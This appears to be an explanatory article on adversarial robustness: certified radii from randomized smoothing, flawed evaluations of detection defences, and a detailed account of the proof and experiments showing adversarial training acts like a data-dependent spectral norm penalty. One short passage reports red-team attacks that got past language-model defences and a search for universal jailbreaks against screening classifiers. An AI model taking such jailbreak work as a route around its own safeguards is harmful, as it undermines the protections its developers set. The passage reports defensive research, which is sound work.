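R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

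The proof works because an attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies assigned to each class cannot change much. With two classes, a move of length r can reduce the winner's share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) at worst, which equals one half when r = R. The proof holds however the attacker found the change, whereas new attacks could defeat the noise test because it relies on an assumption about how the change was found.

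The guarantee covers whether the prediction can change, not whether it is correct. Cohen and colleagues estimated p_A from 100,000 noisy copies of each image because it can't be calculated exactly for a large network, so each certificate has a small, known probability of error. They also trained the base network on noisy images because it must classify them well. On ImageNet, they certified correct predictions for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, alters each value by about a third of one brightness step. Roth and colleagues' ImageNet budget of 2/255 allows changes about six times as long.

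### Detection as a defence since then

Researchers now expect anyone who proposes a detector to test it against attackers who know how it works. For images, this test is fairly well defined. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by Carlini, explains that there is basically one way to generate adversarial examples, gradient descent, so an evaluator knows what to try. Even so, weak evaluations continued to pass peer review. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence that was accepted at one of the main computer security conferences despite a bug in its evaluation code. Changing one line reduced the model's accuracy under attack to 0%.

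Language models are harder to evaluate because text is made of separate words and symbols, so an attacker cannot change it by tiny amounts as they can pixel values. Evaluators therefore combine automated searches with people who try to get past the defence by hand. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2025) did both in *The Attacker Moves Second* and got past most of twelve recent defences, some of them detectors, more than 90% of the time.

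Detection has done better where developers put a lot of work into it and measured the attackers' effort. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers that screen both the requests to one of Anthropic's language models and its answers. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer most of a set of forbidden questions in full detail, and found none for an early version. That version also refused too many harmless requests, but a later one increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing. These results are evidence that getting past the classifiers takes a lot of work, which can be enough to deter many attackers. Unlike a certified radius, they don't rule out an attack that the testers failed to find.

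## In what sense is adversarial training a form of regularization?

Under certain conditions, training a network on attacked images has the same effect as adding a penalty to its loss for how far a small change to an image can move the logits. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved this for changes measured by Euclidean length in *Adversarial Training Generalizes Data-dependent Spectral Norm Regularization*, and their NeurIPS paper extended the proof to other norms. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't meet the conditions exactly, but in their experiments it produced networks much like those trained with the penalty.

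Regularization adds a penalty so that training favours some solutions over others, such as those with small weights. In a linear model where the score for the correct class is the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, an attacker who can move x by at most ε in L2 norm lowers the score most by moving x directly against w, which reduces it by ε‖w‖. Training against that attacker therefore amounts to penalizing the weights by ε‖w‖. Researchers had already proved equivalences of this kind for linear regression and support vector machines. A deep network has no single w, so Roth and colleagues built their penalty from its Jacobian, which describes how the network responds near a given image.

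### How far a matrix can stretch a change

The operator norm of a matrix is the most that it can enlarge an input of size one. It depends on how one measures sizes, so the (p, q) operator norm uses the Lp norm for inputs and the Lq norm for outputs:

‖J‖_{p,q} = max of ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖_p ≤ 1

When both are Euclidean lengths (p = q = 2), this is the spectral norm. A two-by-two matrix turns the unit circle of inputs into an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's axes. The spectral norm is the larger singular value. The dominant singular vector is the input direction that the matrix maps onto the long axis, so an attacker can move the outputs furthest by pushing the input in that direction.

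The power method finds this direction by repeating one step. For the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), it can start from the direction v = (1, 0). Each step multiplies v by A, multiplies the result by the transpose of A, and rescales it to length one to get the new v. The length of Av is the current estimate of the spectral norm.

| Direction v | Av | Length of Av |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2.000 |
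| (0.894, 0.447) | (2.236, 0.447) | 2.280 |
| (0.857, 0.514) | (2.229, 0.514) | 2.288 |

The singular values of A are about 2.288 and 0.874. Each round multiplies the part of v along the dominant direction by 2.288² and the other part by 0.874², so the ratio of the dominant part to the other grows by a factor of nearly seven. If A were a network's Jacobian, and the network were linear around the image, an attacker limited to an L2 perturbation of 0.1 could move the outputs by at most about 0.229.

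### Penalising the weights or the Jacobian

Many image classifiers use ReLUs, units that pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any given image, each ReLU is therefore either on or off. As long as a change to the image switches none of them, the network behaves as a linear function, and its Jacobian is a product of the layers' weight matrices with some rows set to zero:

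J(x) = W_L · Φ_{L−1}(x) · W_{L−1} · … · Φ_1(x) · W_1

Here each Φ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which units are active. The space of images divides into regions, each with its own pattern of active units and its own Jacobian.

Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato had proposed penalising the spectral norm of every layer's weights by adding (λ/2) Σ σ(W_ℓ)² to the loss, where σ is the spectral norm. This penalty is global because it doesn't depend on any image. It limits the spectral norm of the Jacobian, which can never exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms, but that product can be a large overestimate. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together leave the input unchanged, so the spectral norm of their Jacobian is only 1.

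Roth and colleagues penalised the Jacobian at each training image, with the term (λ/2) σ(J(x))², instead of using a global penalty. They argue that a good robust classifier would be almost constant within each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. A global penalty discourages those sharp changes even where no images lie, while a data-dependent one acts mainly around the data. However, the global bound holds for unseen images as well as the training set, and it requires less computation. Each round of the power method on the Jacobian takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so ten rounds require roughly as much computation as a ten-step PGD attack.

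### PGD as a power method

PGD makes the same forward and backward passes. After the forward pass, the attacker's loss determines a direction u in which to push the logits, and the backward pass multiplies u by the transpose of the Jacobian J to get the change to the image. If the loss is the distance the logits have moved, u points along that movement. Inside one linear region, the movement is J times the current change to the image, so a round of PGD multiplies by J and then by its transpose, as the power method does.

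Theorem 1 of the NeurIPS version makes this exact under the following conditions:

- The network is built from ReLUs, and the budget ε is small enough that every permitted change leaves all of them in the same on-or-off state.
- The step size α tends to infinity.
- The attacker has an Lp budget and maximises ‖f(x*) − f(x)‖_q, the Lq norm of the change in the logits.
- p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞. (The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values.)

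An infinite step would seem to throw the image out of the budget altogether, but the projection brings it back to the edge. The effect is to erase the attacker's previous position, so that each round ends at x + εv, where v is the newest direction alone. The power method keeps no memory of earlier directions either. Under these conditions, adversarial training minimises the average of

ℓ(y, f(x)) + λε · ‖J(x)‖_{p,q}

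The budget has become part of the strength of the penalty, and doubling ε has the same effect as doubling λ.

If both maxima could be computed exactly, this equality would follow directly from the definition of the operator norm. The theorem also shows that the two iterative procedures agree step by step, so they make the same errors. For p = q = 2, the power method normally converges to the true spectral norm. For some other pairs, including p = ∞ with q = 2, computing the operator norm is NP-hard, and the iteration can stop at a value below the true norm. Consider the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0, 2) under an L∞ budget, where each round keeps only the signs of the new direction. Starting from (1, 1), the method returns (1, 1) every round and gives a norm of 2.236, although (1, −1) gives 3.606. A PGD attacker starting there would also be stuck, and a defender who trained against that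 attacker would be penalising 2.236 instead of the true norm of 3.606.

### Why single-step training protects poorly

Adversarial training with a single gradient step takes little compute, but networks trained this way often fail against iterative attacks. Roth and colleagues explain this as a power method stopped too early, because one backward pass from whatever direction the loss supplies generally gives a poor approximation to the dominant singular vector. For the matrix A above, suppose the loss first pushes only the second output, so u = (0, 1). One backward pass gives the direction (0, 1), which A stretches by a factor of 1.414. The next round gives 2.236 and the one after it 2.287. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, training on the single-step attack would prepare the network for an output movement of 0.141, while an iterative attack could cause 0.229.

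The explanation fits an attacker whose loss is the distance between logits, but it fits cross-entropy, the usual training loss, less well. With two classes, cross-entropy always pushes the two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts, so within one linear region every L2 step points the same way and further steps gain nothing. Any advantage of iteration must then come from leaving the region. With ten classes, the direction does shift as the probabilities change, so extra steps can help, though not through the same mechanism as the power method.

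The same reasoning led them to doubt penalties on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. This norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm (2.449 versus 2.288 for A), so reducing it helps somewhat, but the penalty also applies to directions that matter less to an attacker. They expect this but report no experiment testing it.

### How close ordinary training comes to the conditions

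Practitioners usually attack with cross-entropy, take small steps and use budgets large enough to switch many ReLUs. Each of these departs from the theorem.

In an appendix, Roth and colleagues show that with cross-entropy, the direction u becomes the network's probabilities minus the one-hot label. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and two others 0.2 and 0.1, then u = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which lowers the correct logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. This direction depends on the label, while the power method's direction depends only on the Jacobian. The appendix therefore shows that the two attacks have the same forward-and-backward form, but doesn't extend the equivalence to cross-entropy.

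The step size seems to matter least. As it increased in training, robustness rose at first and then levelled off, even at very large values. The infinite limit therefore gives results similar to those of a step size a practitioner might choose.

Linearity is the hardest condition to meet. The theorem requires the network to be exactly linear throughout the perturbation budget, which is unlikely at 8/255 with thousands of ReLUs. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence holds approximately while the Jacobian stays roughly constant, and they measured how far the network's features departed from the linear prediction as they perturbed an image. The error stayed small up to about the training budget for adversarially trained and data-dependently regularized networks, even in adversarial directions, but was significantly larger for ordinary networks.

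This supports the approximation for networks that have finished training. It is weaker evidence for the beginning of training, when the network is still ordinary and the linear approximation is least accurate. The equivalence may partly result from the training it is supposed to describe. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a proof allowing ReLUs to switch would be "highly nontrivial", because the effect of each switch depends on the weights and on which other units are on, and they leave it to future work.

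### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10 and a 7-layer convolutional network, with a larger WideResNet, WRN-28-10, for some robustness tests. The attacks took ten steps, with perturbations of up to 1.75 in L2 norm or 8/255 in L∞ norm. To compare the methods fairly, Roth and colleagues set the strength of each penalty so that the network's accuracy on clean images roughly matched that of the adversarially trained network.

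| Training method | Clean accuracy, 7-layer network | Clean accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.9% | not reported |
| Data-dependent spectral norm penalty | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Data-dependent operator norm penalty (for L∞) | 83.0% | not reported |
| Global spectral norm penalty | 81.5% | not reported |

They then measured accuracy under attacks of increasing strength. On both networks, adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty gave about the same accuracy, well above that of ordinary training. The global penalty barely helped, although it had lowered the 7-layer network's clean accuracy by 12 points, more than any other method. Running ten rounds of the power method per update, instead of the recommended one, did not improve its results.

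The singular values followed the same division. The researchers computed all the singular values of the Jacobian of the network's last feature layer at 200 random test images and their attacked versions. Adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty had reduced them considerably, while the global penalty had barely changed them. This is the best evidence that adversarial training acts on the quantity in the theorem, because its training objective does not explicitly penalize large singular values.

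They also found that adversarial changes lined up closely with the dominant singular vectors and less closely with the others. This is weaker evidence for the power-method account, because multiplying any direction by the transposed Jacobian already favours input directions with large singular values, so some alignment would appear even after one step. The alignment declined as the attacks grew larger and the linear approximation got worse.

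In a further experiment on the equivalence, networks were trained on mixtures of the two methods, from all adversarial training to all penalty, and one method could be continuously substituted for the other. Another experiment found that both methods enlarged the regions in which the ReLUs keep their state around real images, but not around random points far from the data, as expected of a penalty that acts at the training images.

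Ten-step attacks are a weak test by later standards. Roth and colleagues say that they stopped at ten steps to save computing time and that their conclusions held with more. But more steps of the same attack might not expose a network whose gradients are misleading. The linearity measurements make that problem less likely here, because gradients are usually informative where a network is nearly linear. Even so, the curves are better evidence that the two methods behave alike under PGD than of how robust either one makes a network.

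### Publication and reception

The earlier version of the paper covered only the L2 case, with a squared distance between logits as the attacker's loss. In its title, adversarial training "generalizes" the penalty, since PGD allows other losses and lets the attacker move around within the budget. The NeurIPS title, in which adversarial training "is a form of" the penalty, fits the broader theorem but is easier to misread as a claim about all adversarial training. The estimated computing time for the experiments rose from 2,500 GPU hours in the earlier version to 6,000 in the NeurIPS version.

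Roth and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS as a ten-minute spotlight on 9 December 2020. The meta-review described the theory as interesting and the analysis as thorough, though the three reviewers were less united. One wrote that the paper made "the best case for PGD that I have seen", but at first worried that the theorem might hold only for budgets too small to matter. Roth and colleagues' reply and the linearity measurements satisfied that reviewer.

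Another reviewer of Roth and colleagues' paper found the theory "not fascinating" because it established a connection without showing how the penalty affects the training of robust classifiers. The reviewer also objected to the unusual loss and to the requirement that the budget stay inside one linear region throughout training, and suggested a theorem that tolerates a limited number of ReLU switches. Roth and colleagues defended the loss by citing earlier work that used distances between logits, but the reviewer replied that those methods still generated their adversarial examples in the standard way, so the objection to the loss still holds. The reviewer also asked for measurements during training, which would have tested the theory's weak point at the start of training.

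The third reviewer considered one dataset insufficient. The final appendix includes robustness curves for a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the methods behaved much as they had on CIFAR-10, so the result is not specific to CIFAR-10. However, both datasets consist of small images in ten classes.

### Jacobian and Lipschitz penalties since then

*A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti et al., 2019) treats spectral norm penalties, gradient penalties and adversarial training as ways to approximate the same measure of a function's size. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia and colleagues (2019) controlled the spectral norms of the weights during adversarial training. Such a global constraint may therefore be useful alongside adversarial training even if it does little alone, as in Roth and colleagues' experiments.

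Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) report in *Exact spectral norm regularization for neural networks* that their method generalises better than earlier spectral penalties and still protects strongly against adversarial noise. They also argue that some earlier reasoning about why Jacobian regularization protects so well can be misleading. A small Jacobian at an image limits how much the network's output changes only near that image, and a prediction's safety also depends on how far the winning logit is ahead.

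The computation required for full adversarial training remained a reason to look for alternatives. In a dissertation, Losch (2024) found that generating attacks for only a small fraction of the training data could give robustness comparable to attacking all of it. Losch also proposed a training loss based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in the input space. If this constant is known to be at most K and the winning logit leads every other by m, no input change with an L2 length below m/(√2 · K) can alter the prediction. With a lead of 4 and K = 2.288, the guaranteed distance is about 1.24. Overestimating K shrinks that distance in proportion, so a hundredfold overestimate, like the one in the two-layer example above, would reduce it to about 0.012.
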